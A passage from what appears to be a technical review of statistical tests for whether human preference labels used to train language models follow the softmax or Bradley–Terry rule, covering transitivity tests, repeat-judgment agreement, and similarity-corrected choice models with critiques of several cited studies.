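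Suppose an annotator judges each pair 100 times and chooses A over B 65 times, B over C 65 times and A over C 75 times. To fit a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the 75% must move to 50%, which lowers twice the log-likelihood by 26.2. To fit the opposite cycle, both 65% figures must move to 50%, which lowers it by 18.3. *T* is the smaller of these two values, 18.3, and is well above the 5% critical value of 4.23. If the shares were 55%, 55% and 60%, *T* would be only 2.0. The annotator's majority choices still wouldn't form a cycle, but there would be too few labels to rule out a cycle in the underlying probabilities.

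The critical value is unusual because the null hypothesis is a region with corners. The chi-square distribution that statistics of this kind normally follow assumes a region that looks flat up close. Toyoda shows that the test is most prone to false positives when A and B are evenly matched, B and C are evenly matched, and C always beats A. From that point, weak transitivity still fails if the true rate of A over B or B over C rises above 50%, but it holds if either rate falls below 50%. Sampling error therefore adds to *T* only when it pushes either observed share below 50%.

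In large samples, both shares are above 50% a quarter of the time, and *T* is 0. Exactly one is below 50% half the time, and *T* then follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Both are below 50% the remaining quarter of the time, which gives two degrees of freedom. This mixture is a chi-bar-square distribution. Its 5% critical value falls between the chi-square values of 3.84 and 5.99 for one and two degrees of freedom. The same critical value works for any number of responses, because the test rejects the null hypothesis only if every set of three passes.

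A 2021 test by Haddenhorst and colleagues assumes that no pair is too close to 50–50. In Toyoda's simulations of the worst case, its false positive rate rose far above the intended 5% as the number of judgments grew, while the new test's rate stayed near 5%. The older test was generally better at confirming transitivity when the preferred item won only 55% of the time.

The test's main practical drawback is that it needs a lot of data. It requires the same number of independent judgments for every pair, so 15 responses, which form 105 pairs, take 10,500 judgments at 100 per pair. Close responses need even more. If the better response wins exactly 55% of the observed judgments on each of three pairs, *T* does not exceed 4.23 until there are about 420 judgments per pair. Passing the test is also only weak evidence for the softmax rule, because weak transitivity supports a ranking of the responses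 but not any particular size of reward gap.

### Measuring violations of strong transitivity

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, adapted Singh and Davidov's work on cyclic preferences into a test of strong transitivity. They first give every item a Borda count, which is its average share of wins against all the others. They then put each set of three items in order of Borda count and measure the deficit

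$$\max\big(\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC}) - p_{AC},\; 0\big)$$

where A has the highest count and C the lowest. The statistic is the average deficit over all sets of three. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which female frogs chose between the calls of three males. They chose the first over the second 63% of the time, the second over the third 84% and the first over the third 69%. Strong transitivity requires at least 84% for the last figure, so the deficit is 15 percentage points.

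Sampling error alone produces some deficit. If three responses are equally good and an annotator judges each pair 20 times, shares of 65%, 60% and 60% would be unremarkable, yet they give a deficit of 5 points. Negative deficits count as zero, so these errors don't average out. Chawla and colleagues therefore need to know how large the deficit would be if every choice probability followed a single curve.

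To estimate this, they fit the best non-decreasing curve relating the difference in Borda counts to the share of wins, without assuming a logistic or other formula. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted curve, with the same number of judgments per pair as the real data, and calculate how often the simulated deficit is at least as large as the observed one. This method, called a bootstrap, needs repeated judgments of nearly every pair. They applied it to repeated choices by seven language models and rejected the single curve in nearly all cases.

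The bootstrap uses Borda gaps in place of reward gaps, which can go wrong when rewards are unevenly spread. For example, suppose eight responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with rewards of 10, 7, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The best response beats the second-best 95% of the time, but their Borda counts differ by only 0.13 because both beat nearly everything else. A response with reward 1 beats one with reward 0 only 73% of the time, yet their counts differ by 0.20. Since the smaller Borda gap has the higher win rate, no non-decreasing curve can fit both, and the simulations would start from the wrong probabilities. Chawla and colleagues justify the substitution only for rewards close to their average.

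Sorting by Borda count can also hide a violation. Taken on their own, the figures for the three rectangles give a deficit of zero, because the Borda counts put the differently shaped rectangle second. The largest figure, 85%, is then for the comparison between first and last, which strong transitivity allows. Like any test of strong transitivity, this one also can't detect a departure as mild as 80% instead of 88%.

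A more serious problem is how Chawla and colleagues interpret a rejection. They state that all random utility models satisfy strong transitivity, and conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices under any independent, identically distributed noise. The conclusion follows, but the statement about random utility models holds only under their narrow definition, which requires that kind of noise. With such noise, the chance of choosing the response with the higher reward depends only on the reward gap and rises with it. If B's reward lies between those of A and C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C, so strong transitivity follows.

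Random utility models in the usual sense also allow correlated errors, which can violate strong transitivity. Suppose every response has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and A is better than B by 0.5. A and B are two drafts of the same answer, so an annotator who overrates one tends to overrate the other, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. C is a different answer, as good as B, with an independent error. The annotator chooses A over B 94% of the time, because most of the error cancels, but A over C only 64% of the time. The annotator chooses B over C half the time, so strong transitivity would require them to choose A over C at least 94% of the time. Independent errors can have the same effect if some responses are much harder to judge than others.

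These choices all come from one set of rewards. Rejecting strong transitivity is evidence against the softmax rule and every other model with a single curve, but it therefore doesn't show that the chooser has more than one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that they can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings.

### Mixtures of transitive orders

An annotator may instead have a consistent ranking at any given moment, but a different one at other times. The null hypothesis is then that each judgment follows a ranking drawn at random from a fixed mixture. Even weak transitivity can fail under this hypothesis. If the ranking is ABC a third of the time, BCA a third and CAB a third, the annotator chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. Random utility models include this mixture, so they don't guarantee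 weak transitivity.

Mixtures do have to satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality:

$$1 \le P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2$$

Any ranking of three responses agrees with either one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the average number of agreements over many rankings must lie between 1 and 2. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober turned this bound into a statistical test in 2011 and extended it to more than three options. The test requires only the share of choices for each pair.

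Birnbaum objects that the triangle inequality assumes people never make mistakes. In his example, a person has the fixed ranking ABC but errs on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. The shares for A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. They sum to 2.1, which violates the inequality even though the person's preferences are transitive. The test can also miss intransitive preferences. Suppose a person holds one cycle of preferences a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time and the ranking ABC otherwise. The same three shares are now 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak transitivity, although the preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

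Chawla and colleagues allow for mistakes by fitting a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each answer comes from one of up to five sets of rewards, chosen at random, and each set has its own lapse rate. They judge the mixture by how well it predicts pairs left out of the fitting, which guards against favoring it merely for having more parameters. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four sets well but did worse with five. Better predictions don't establish that the sets of rewards exist, since correlated errors could produce similar choices.

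### Separating errors from changes of mind

Birnbaum argues that no test based only on the share of choices for each pair can settle whether someone's preferences are transitive, because mixtures of transitive preferences and mixtures of cyclic preferences can give identical shares. His alternative, the true-and-error model, uses the pattern of answers when people judge the same pairs twice in one session. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a session, so any reversal is a mistake.

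Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers A to B in a given session, and let *e* be the probability of a mistake on that pair. The probability of choosing A both times is

$$p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)\,e^2$$

The probability of giving two different answers is 2*e*(1 − *e*), which doesn't depend on *p*. If 18% of the answers change, for example, the error rate is 10%. Each pair has its own error rate, so the model doesn't require mistakes to follow any particular curve.

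Asking about each of three pairs twice gives 64 possible patterns of answers. The model explains their frequencies with three error rates and the probabilities of eight sets of true preferences: six rankings and two cycles. The null hypothesis is that both cycles have probability zero. A researcher fits the model with and without this restriction and tests whether allowing cycles improves the fit by more than chance would.

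Birnbaum tried this on 22 people, who answered each question twice in each of 30 sessions. He used gambles designed to produce cyclic preferences. One offered equal chances of 15, 15 or 3 pounds, another a certain 10 pounds, and a third equal chances of 27, 5 or 5 pounds. The first gamble has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the second, the second has a 2/3 chance of paying more than the third, and the third has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the first. Someone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences. Most participants' choices were consistent with transitivity, but seven people showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time.

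Fourteen participants also showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study. For 21 of the 22, the number of changed answers was positively correlated with the time between sessions. These patterns are a problem for the other tests when researchers use them on people, because most of those tests treat repeated judgments as independent. If an annotator's answers within a session tend to agree, 100 judgments contain less information than 100 independent ones, and the usual standard errors are too small.

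The true-and-error model tests whether an annotator's true preferences are transitive, and so form a ranking, but not whether their choices follow the softmax rule. An annotator with *β* = 1 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fits the model perfectly, with a single true ranking and error rates of 27%, 27% and 12%. So does an annotator with the same ranking and any other error rates below 50%, including rates that violate the product rule. The product rule therefore needs a separate test. The error estimates also depend on people judging the pair afresh the second time. An annotator who remembers their first answer may repeat a mistake, which the model would then count as a true preference.

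## Repeat-judgment tests

A person who follows the softmax rule will sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. A researcher can measure this noise by showing an annotator the same pair of responses twice, without using any others.

### What the softmax rule predicts

Suppose an annotator chooses A over B with probability *p* each time, and the second judgment is independent of the first. They choose A both times with probability *p*² and B both times with probability (1 − *p*)². Repeat agreement, the share of comparisons on which they give the same answer twice, is therefore

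$$R = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving this for the probability of the likelier answer gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2R - 1}}{2}$$

If *R* is 68%, √(2*R* − 1) is 0.6 and *p* is 0.8. The odds are then 4 to 1, so *β* times the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Someone who changes their answer on almost a third of pairs may still pick the better response four times out of five.

This calculation treats every pair as equally difficult. To see what happens when difficulty varies, rewrite the formula as

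$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

Average agreement depends on the average squared distance between *p* and one half, and very different mixtures of pairs can share the same average.

| Pairs in the dataset | Repeat agreement | How often the annotator gives their likelier answer |
|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Half at 90%, half at 64% | 68% | 77% |
| 36% always the same answer, 64% coin flips | 68% | 68% |

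The first and last rows are the extremes. For any mixture, the figure in the last column lies between *R* and the value of *p* that the formula gives.

A third judgment doesn't narrow this range, because the chance that all three match is (3*R* − 1)/2, which is 52% in every row. A fourth judgment helps, because the four split two against two on 15% of pairs in the first row and 24% in the last. With four judgments on each of about 70 pairs, that difference reaches two standard errors.

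### Agreement within a person and between people

Suppose that 80% of the labels on a pair favour A. Every annotator might pick A with probability 0.8, or 80% of annotators might always pick A and the other 20% always pick B. If each person labels the pair only once, the two populations look identical, and two different people agree 68% of the time in both. If each person labels the pair again, the noisy annotators repeat their first answer 68% of the time and the fixed ones 100%.

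The general relationship is simple. Let *p_i* be the chance that annotator *i* picks A, and let *p̄* be the average over annotators. Average repeat agreement is 1 − 2*p̄* plus twice the average of *p_i*². Two people chosen at random agree with probability 1 − 2*p̄* + 2*p̄*². Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_{\text{within}} - R_{\text{between}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

We can test for this difference. The null hypothesis is that all annotators share the same rewards and the same *β*, which implies that people agree with themselves exactly as often as with each other. If they agree with themselves more often, the annotators differ in some way.

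Annotators can agree with themselves more often than with each other without differing in taste. If half of them pick A 95% of the time and the other half pick it 65% of the time, they all prefer A, but some are more careful than others. An annotator who judges the same pair twice then gives the same answer 72.5% of the time on average, while two randomly chosen annotators agree 68% of the time. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 800 repeats and as many comparisons between people. Telling differences in taste from differences in care also requires a model of how annotators vary.

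Annotators may also understand the question differently. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer on every repeat while disagreeing with the other, and no number of repeats would show that they were answering different questions.

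The same formula applies to one person over time. If an annotator's *p* shifts from session to session, repeats within a session agree more often than repeats in different sessions, by twice the variance of *p* across sessions. True-and-error models use a similar comparison. Equal agreement rates within and between sessions support the usual loss function's assumption that labels are independent.

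### Designing the repeats

Memory inflates repeat agreement. Suppose an annotator with a *p* of 0.8 recognises a quarter of the pairs and copies their earlier answers. Agreement rises from 68% to 76%, and a researcher who doesn't know about the copying infers a *p* of 0.86. A longer delay between judgments reduces copying but gives preferences more time to change. Researchers can also hide the earlier answers and leave the repeats unmarked. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), a study of which actions people want from robots, left its repeats unmarked. Each of ten participants judged 20 scenarios twice, and the final scores gave more weight to participants who agreed with themselves more often.

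Weighting people by repeat agreement can favour those who choose by position if the responses stay in the same order. Someone who always picks the first response has a repeat agreement of 100%, which falls to zero if the researcher swaps the order.

Milder position bias is harder to see in the agreement rate. If an annotator picks the better response 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second, repeat agreement averages 61% with the order unchanged and 59% with it swapped. The difference is the square of the gap between the two probabilities (0.15² ≈ 0.02), so detecting it at two standard errors would take over 3,000 repeats of each kind.

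The changed answers are much more informative. An annotator who changes their answer after the two outputs swap positions has picked the same position twice. If noise is the only cause, "first both times" and "second both times" are equally common. With the bias just described, they occur on 28% and 13% of swapped repeats, respectively. About 70 swapped repeats are enough for that difference to reach two standard errors.

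*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read the responses they compare, found no overall tendency to choose the first or second response (*p* = 0.593). A test of the overall tendency would miss individual biases if some people favour the first response and others the second. Repeating comparisons with the response order swapped can detect these individual biases, provided each person judges enough repeats.

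Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that each annotator repeat at least 15 to 20 items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. That seems too few repeats to judge individual annotators. With 20 repeats, an annotator whose true agreement rate is 68% gets 13.6 matches on average and one who flips a coin gets 10, but the standard error is about two matches, or 10 percentage points. In their cost example, each of five annotators repeats 100 items out of 2,000, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget and reduces the standard error to about 5 percentage points.

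### Repeated ratings

Exact matches are a poor measure for ratings on a long scale, because someone who gives a response 71 and later 73 has hardly changed their mind. Researchers often report test-retest reliability instead, which is the correlation between the first and second ratings. If each rating is a stable value plus an independent error, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{stable values})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{stable values}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{errors})}$$

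Suppose the stable values have a standard deviation of 20 points and the errors have one of 10. Reliability is then 400/500, or 0.8. If the same annotator rates more similar responses, whose stable values have a standard deviation of 10, reliability falls to 0.5 even though the annotator is no noisier. To measure the noise itself, a researcher can divide the standard deviation of the changes between the two ratings by √2.

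Neither figure tests the softmax rule, because both depend only on the size of the errors, and the rule also requires their distribution to have a particular shape. Gumbel and normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 points give exactly the same reliability. If the annotator used the same noisy impressions to choose between two responses 10 points apart, they would pick the better one 78% of the time with Gumbel errors and 76% of the time with normal errors.

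*Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of translation ratings, measures disagreement both within and between annotators as the average absolute difference between two ratings of the same translation. That puts them on one scale, but if one annotator rates every translation 10 points lower than a colleague, this adds to the measured disagreement between them even though they rank the translations identically. In a choice between two responses, this strictness cancels out because it lowers both scores equally.

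Short scales are less affected by small changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The average change was at most a third of a point. They gave the maximum rating on 46 of 48 checks in which the two responses were identical, so careless errors probably explain few of the changes. These are judgments of similarity, and people may be less consistent about which response they prefer.

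### How often people repeat their choices

Repeat tests on preference labels are rare. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets seldom include two judgments of the same output by the same person. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception, a study of whether people like answers that draw on what an assistant remembers about them. Participants supplied queries and memories from their own ChatGPT accounts. For each query, they compared a response written with access to those memories with one written without them, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

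Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of their pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. In the repeat-agreement formula, these rates correspond to scaled gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9.

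The softmax rule predicts a difference in this direction, since larger gaps should produce steadier choices, but so does any rule in which accuracy rises with the gap. The difference between the two groups is also only about 1.4 standard errors. The 95% interval for the overall rate is about 57% to 78% if the comparisons are independent, but it should be wider because they came from only ten people.

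The middle of the scale was "about the same", so a participant who failed to repeat a preference may have moved to a tie instead of reversing it. Ties made up 18% of the labels the study kept. If every pair had an 18% chance of a tie, 68% agreement would mean that participants favoured the better response in 91% of the judgments where they picked a side, well above the 80% estimate of *p*.

The researchers cite low repeat agreement as a reason for excluding slight preferences when they test their reward model. The model correctly predicts 72.8% of the clear preferences, which they describe as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%. But the best possible accuracy can be higher than repeat agreement, just as it can be higher than agreement between experts. Ignoring ties, if repeat agreement is 74%, the best possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%, depending on how difficulty varies across the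 pairs. The lower figure applies only if participants were certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

Nobody can compare within-person and between-person agreement on these labels, because each participant judged answers to their own queries. Borrowing a between-person figure from another study would also be a mistake. The experts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, more often than these ten people agreed with themselves. With independent judgments on the same set of pairs, that could happen only by chance, but the two studies used different pairs and different answer scales.

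Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger repeat study, on moral choices instead of language model outputs. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats, which appeared twice per session and again in every later session. They randomised which patient appeared on the left and the order of the patients' features. They analysed responses from the 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions.

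On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the participant's usual one, depending on the scenario. Two answers from the same person would differ from each other more often than that. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, two of their answers match 68% of the time, and at 94% they match 89% of the time. Having few repeats also makes the usual answer look more dominant than it is. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would give their more common answer about 66% of the time on average.

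The kidney study provides better evidence than the memory study that agreement depends on the reward gap. Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers on the other scenarios and used it to estimate the reward gap between the two patients in each repeated scenario. People changed their answers significantly more often when the estimated gap was small. The estimates came from different questions, so the repeated answers couldn't have produced this pattern by themselves. The test doesn't check whether agreement rises with the gap along the logistic curve.

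Some of the changes were probably not independent noise. Models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Some participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, perhaps because they were tired or because they had a clearer view of what they valued. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), asked similar kidney questions ten times over two weeks and varied only the presentation order. It also points out that a changed answer can reflect a passing mood or a real change of mind.

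### Similar prompts in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored language model responses in conversations. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Neither dataset was designed as a repeat test, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's numerical representations of text to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

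| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These figures come from the version of the paper published at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Most of the pairs are similar prompts rather than exact repeats, so the figures are not repeat agreement rates. Even ratings of exact repeats can easily differ by more than a 15-point threshold. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, 29% of repeated ratings differ by 15 points or more. That rises to 40% if the two prompts deserve ratings 10 points apart.

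The PRISM row also seems to combine two samples. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits that larger pool much better than it fits the 683 pairs.

In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs to be the same request in different words. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records students' grades and the other asks what personal details it records. By the appendix's definitions, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations are cases where a person rated the prompts as Ghafouri and colleagues expected, with a gap of more than 15 points.

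The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the observations and by more than 30 in 17%. Two differently worded requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7. The gap between the averages suggests that the wording affected many people in the same way, though some may have thought that "ignoring alarms" made the first request worse.

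Two questions about finding weaknesses in software had almost the same average rating, 48.2 and 49.3, so the changes between them look more like noise, though the noise doesn't look the same for everyone. Of the 90 people who rated both questions, 33 gave ratings that differed by more than 15 points, and 20 gave ratings that differed by more than 30. If all the changes followed a single logistic distribution, 33 changes above 15 points would imply only about nine above 30, and a normal distribution would imply about six. Some annotators may be much noisier than others, or people may occasionally lapse. Either would be a problem for a model with one *β*, but neither rules out the softmax rule for an individual annotator.

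Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is biased in one direction. They split the PluriHarms annotators at the median of an inconsistency score and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The score measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, compared with random sets of prompts that the person rated, so it doesn't use repeats either. Someone who gives 95 to every prompt about weapons counts as consistent, while someone who gives 10 to a history question and 95 to a request for bomb instructions may not. The harsher ratings could come from people who draw fewer distinctions within a theme.

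The paper's main result is that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulations, which drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages, although only the first comes from removing inconsistent annotators. Removing a random half of the annotators would also flip some labels, because the average person's rating of some prompts is close to the cut-off of 50, so the 17 should be compared with the number that flip in that case.

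### Does an inconsistent answer mean there is no preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret inconsistency using two older ideas from the study of surveys and decisions. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly correlated with their answers to the same questions at another time, which suggested that many had no stable view. The second is the constructed preference, a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This idea is associated with the psychologist Paul Slovic.

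The researchers picked out 44 cases in PRISM where one person had given different scores to the same response to the same prompt. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

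All 44 cases already differed by at least 15 points, so they can't show how often people are inconsistent. The researchers also classified the cases partly by whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

A defender of random utility models can reply that weak preferences produce inconsistent answers. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a scaled reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10, and repeats their answer only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, but they object that random utility models don't distinguish a weak preference from a non-attitude, or from answers that change with wording and presentation order.

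The reply holds up fairly well for non-attitudes when the labels are choices. If an annotator with no opinion flips a fair coin, the softmax rule assigns the two responses equal rewards. Such labels waste money and, when mixed with other people's, shrink the learned reward gaps much as a higher lapse rate would, but they don't favour either response. Non-attitudes are more of a problem for ratings, because a person with no opinion still has to give a number, and may habitually give a high or low one.

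If an annotator reads a response as balanced in one session and evasive in the next, the average of their answers may still be a reasonable summary of their view. Answers that depend on wording or order are more damaging, because a reward model can fit these effects as if they were differences in reward. Repeating a comparison with the responses swapped can detect an effect of order, and repeating it with paraphrased text can detect an effect of wording.

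Repeats alone can't separate a non-attitude from indifference, since both lead to agreement of about 50%, but a small change to one of the responses could. If an annotator is indifferent between two answers and a researcher corrects a minor error in one, the annotator should then choose that answer more often. Under the softmax rule with *β* = 1, an improvement worth one unit of reward raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 73%. An annotator with no attitude towards the content would still choose each answer about half the time. Even the person who scored the greeting at 10, 50 and 100 would presumably choose it over gibberish every time, which would suggest that they had a preference about greetings but no settled way of turning it into a number.

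## Tests with three or more responses

An annotator can pass every pairwise test, however many labels are collected, and still break the softmax rule when choosing among three responses. Suppose A and B are different answers, B′ is a paraphrase of B, and the annotator splits evenly on every pair. The product rule then holds exactly and the three fitted rewards are equal, so the softmax rule predicts that the annotator will choose each response a third of the time when offered all three. The annotator might instead choose A half the time and B and B′ a quarter of the time each.

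### Holding two responses fixed

Under the softmax rule, the log odds of A over B are *β*(*r_A* − *r_B*) in every choice set that contains both. This makes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) testable. A researcher keeps A and B, adds a third response C, and measures

$$\Delta L = \log\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B,C\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B,C\})} - \log\frac{P(A \mid \{A,B\})}{P(B \mid \{A,B\})}$$

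The null hypothesis is that *ΔL* is zero, and testing it doesn't require knowing *β* or any reward. In the example above, the odds of A over B go from 1:1 to 2:1, so *ΔL* is ln 2, or 0.69. About 80 choices from each set are enough for that shift to reach two standard errors, and about 160 give an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

The odds can shift for reasons other than similarity. Suppose A is better than B by 3, C is as good as A, *β* is 1 and the annotator chooses at random 10% of the time. Adding C then lowers the odds of A over B from 9.8:1 to 8.6:1. Pooling labels from different people can also shift the odds. Suppose C gives B's answer in different words, half of a group always wants A's answer, and the other half always wants B's in either wording. The group then chooses A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each, although each person may follow the softmax rule with a very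 large *β*. Testing whether one annotator satisfies IIA therefore requires many choices from that annotator.

### Near-duplicate responses

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the problem of similar options in a 1960 review of Luce's book. It also applies to language models, which often give the same answer in different words when sampled repeatedly. Pitis gives an example with ten paraphrases of one response and a single distinct response, all equally good. Under the softmax rule, the distinct response is chosen one time in eleven, but it would be chosen half the time against just one of the paraphrases.

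If the annotator decides between the two answers first, the distinct response keeps its 50% and each paraphrase gets 5%, so the distinct response is ten times as likely to be chosen as any one paraphrase. A reward model fitted to these choices with the softmax rule would score the distinct response ln 10, or 2.3, above each paraphrase, even though the annotator thinks they are equally good.

The maximum-entropy derivation can't settle which prediction is right, because entropy depends on what counts as one option. The entropy of the choice has two parts:

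$$H = H(\text{answer}) + \sum_k P_k\, H(\text{wording within answer } k)$$

where *P_k* is the probability of choosing answer *k*. If the modeller counts all eleven wordings, an even split among them has an entropy of ln 11, or 2.40, while an even split between the two answers has only 1.84. The principle therefore favours the paraphrases. If the modeller counts only the two answers, the second term disappears and 50:50 has the highest entropy. The constraint on average reward doesn't help, since every response has the same reward.

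### Correcting for similarity

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, keep the exponential but divide each option's weight by its total similarity to the options on offer:

$$P(i) \propto \frac{\exp(r_i)}{\sum_j s(i,j)}$$

Here *s(i, j)* is highest when two options have identical features and falls towards zero as they become more different. The rule divides the weight of each of ten exact duplicates by ten, so together they count as one option. Bobu and colleagues designed the rule for paths through space and measured similarity with a bell curve over the distance between the paths' features.

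The correction makes no difference to a choice between two responses. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so both weights are divided by the same number and the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Only tests with three or more responses can distinguish this rule from the ordinary softmax.

Bobu and colleagues tested the corrected rule on 80 participants recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. Each participant chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. In one group, 47.5% took the left route over an equally long route on the right. The other group, of 37 people, had two extra routes on the right. The softmax rule predicts that 23% of this group would go left, and the corrected rule predicts 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction (*p* < 0.05) but not from the corrected one (*p* = 0.4).

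This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test treats the 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for its sampling error reduces the gap between the result and the softmax prediction to about 1.8 standard errors. Each participant also made just one choice, so the result could reflect a mix of people who prefer going left and people who prefer going right. Choosing a route on a small grid also involves far less reading than comparing model outputs.

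### When the correction changes the inferred reward

Bobu and colleagues argue that the softmax rule learns too much from a choice that has few similar alternatives and too little from a choice that has many. To see when this is true, group identical responses together and let *n_c* be the number of copies in group *c*. Suppose the annotator picks a response from group *c*, and we want to compare two hypotheses about the rewards, *θ₁* and *θ₂*. The choice multiplies the odds of *θ₁* over *θ₂* by

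$$\frac{\exp(r_{\theta_1}(c))}{\exp(r_{\theta_2}(c))} \times \frac{\sum_{c'} n_{c'} \exp(r_{\theta_2}(c'))}{\sum_{c'} n_{c'} \exp(r_{\theta_1}(c'))}$$

The corrected rule gives the same formula with every *n* set to 1. The size of the chosen group cancels from the first fraction, so duplicates affect the inference only through the sums over all the options the annotator had.

For example, an annotator might choose among one concise answer and three copies of a detailed one. The concise answer is better by 1 under *θ₁*, and the detailed one is better by 1 under *θ₂*. If the annotator picks the concise answer, the softmax rule multiplies the odds of *θ₁* by 4.35 and the corrected rule by 2.72. If the annotator picks a detailed copy, the softmax rule multiplies the odds of *θ₂* by only 1.70, while the corrected rule again multiplies them by 2.72. Bobu and colleagues describe this pattern.

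This doesn't always hold. Suppose that *θ₁* gives a reward of 1 to answers with a source and 0 to the rest, and *θ₂* does the same for jokes. The choice set contains a concise answer with a source, three copies of a detailed answer with a source, and a joke. If the annotator picks the concise answer, the softmax rule multiplies the odds of *θ₁* by 1.54 and the corrected rule by 1.99. The softmax update is too small for this response, which has no duplicates, because under *θ₁* the softmax rule also gives probability to each of the three detailed copies.

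The correction helps only if people treat similar options as one. When Bobu and colleagues simulated choices from each rule, inference worked better with the rule that had generated them. They also collected demonstrations from 12 people guiding a robot arm. With the correction, the rewards inferred from a single demonstration generally depended less on which alternative paths the researchers sampled, but when they combined all 12 demonstrations, the correction made the results less stable.

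### What rankings can test

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks *y₁* first, *y₂* second and so on is a product of softmax choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} \exp(\beta r_j)}$$

Each factor is the probability of a choice from the responses not yet ranked. The model uses the same *β* for every place, so a researcher can estimate *β* times the reward gaps from first places alone, then from later places, and check that the two estimates agree. Annotators who choose the winner carefully and then rush the rest would have a lower *β* for later places. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study in which people ranked language models after talking to them, fits one model to the top choices alone and others to the full rankings.

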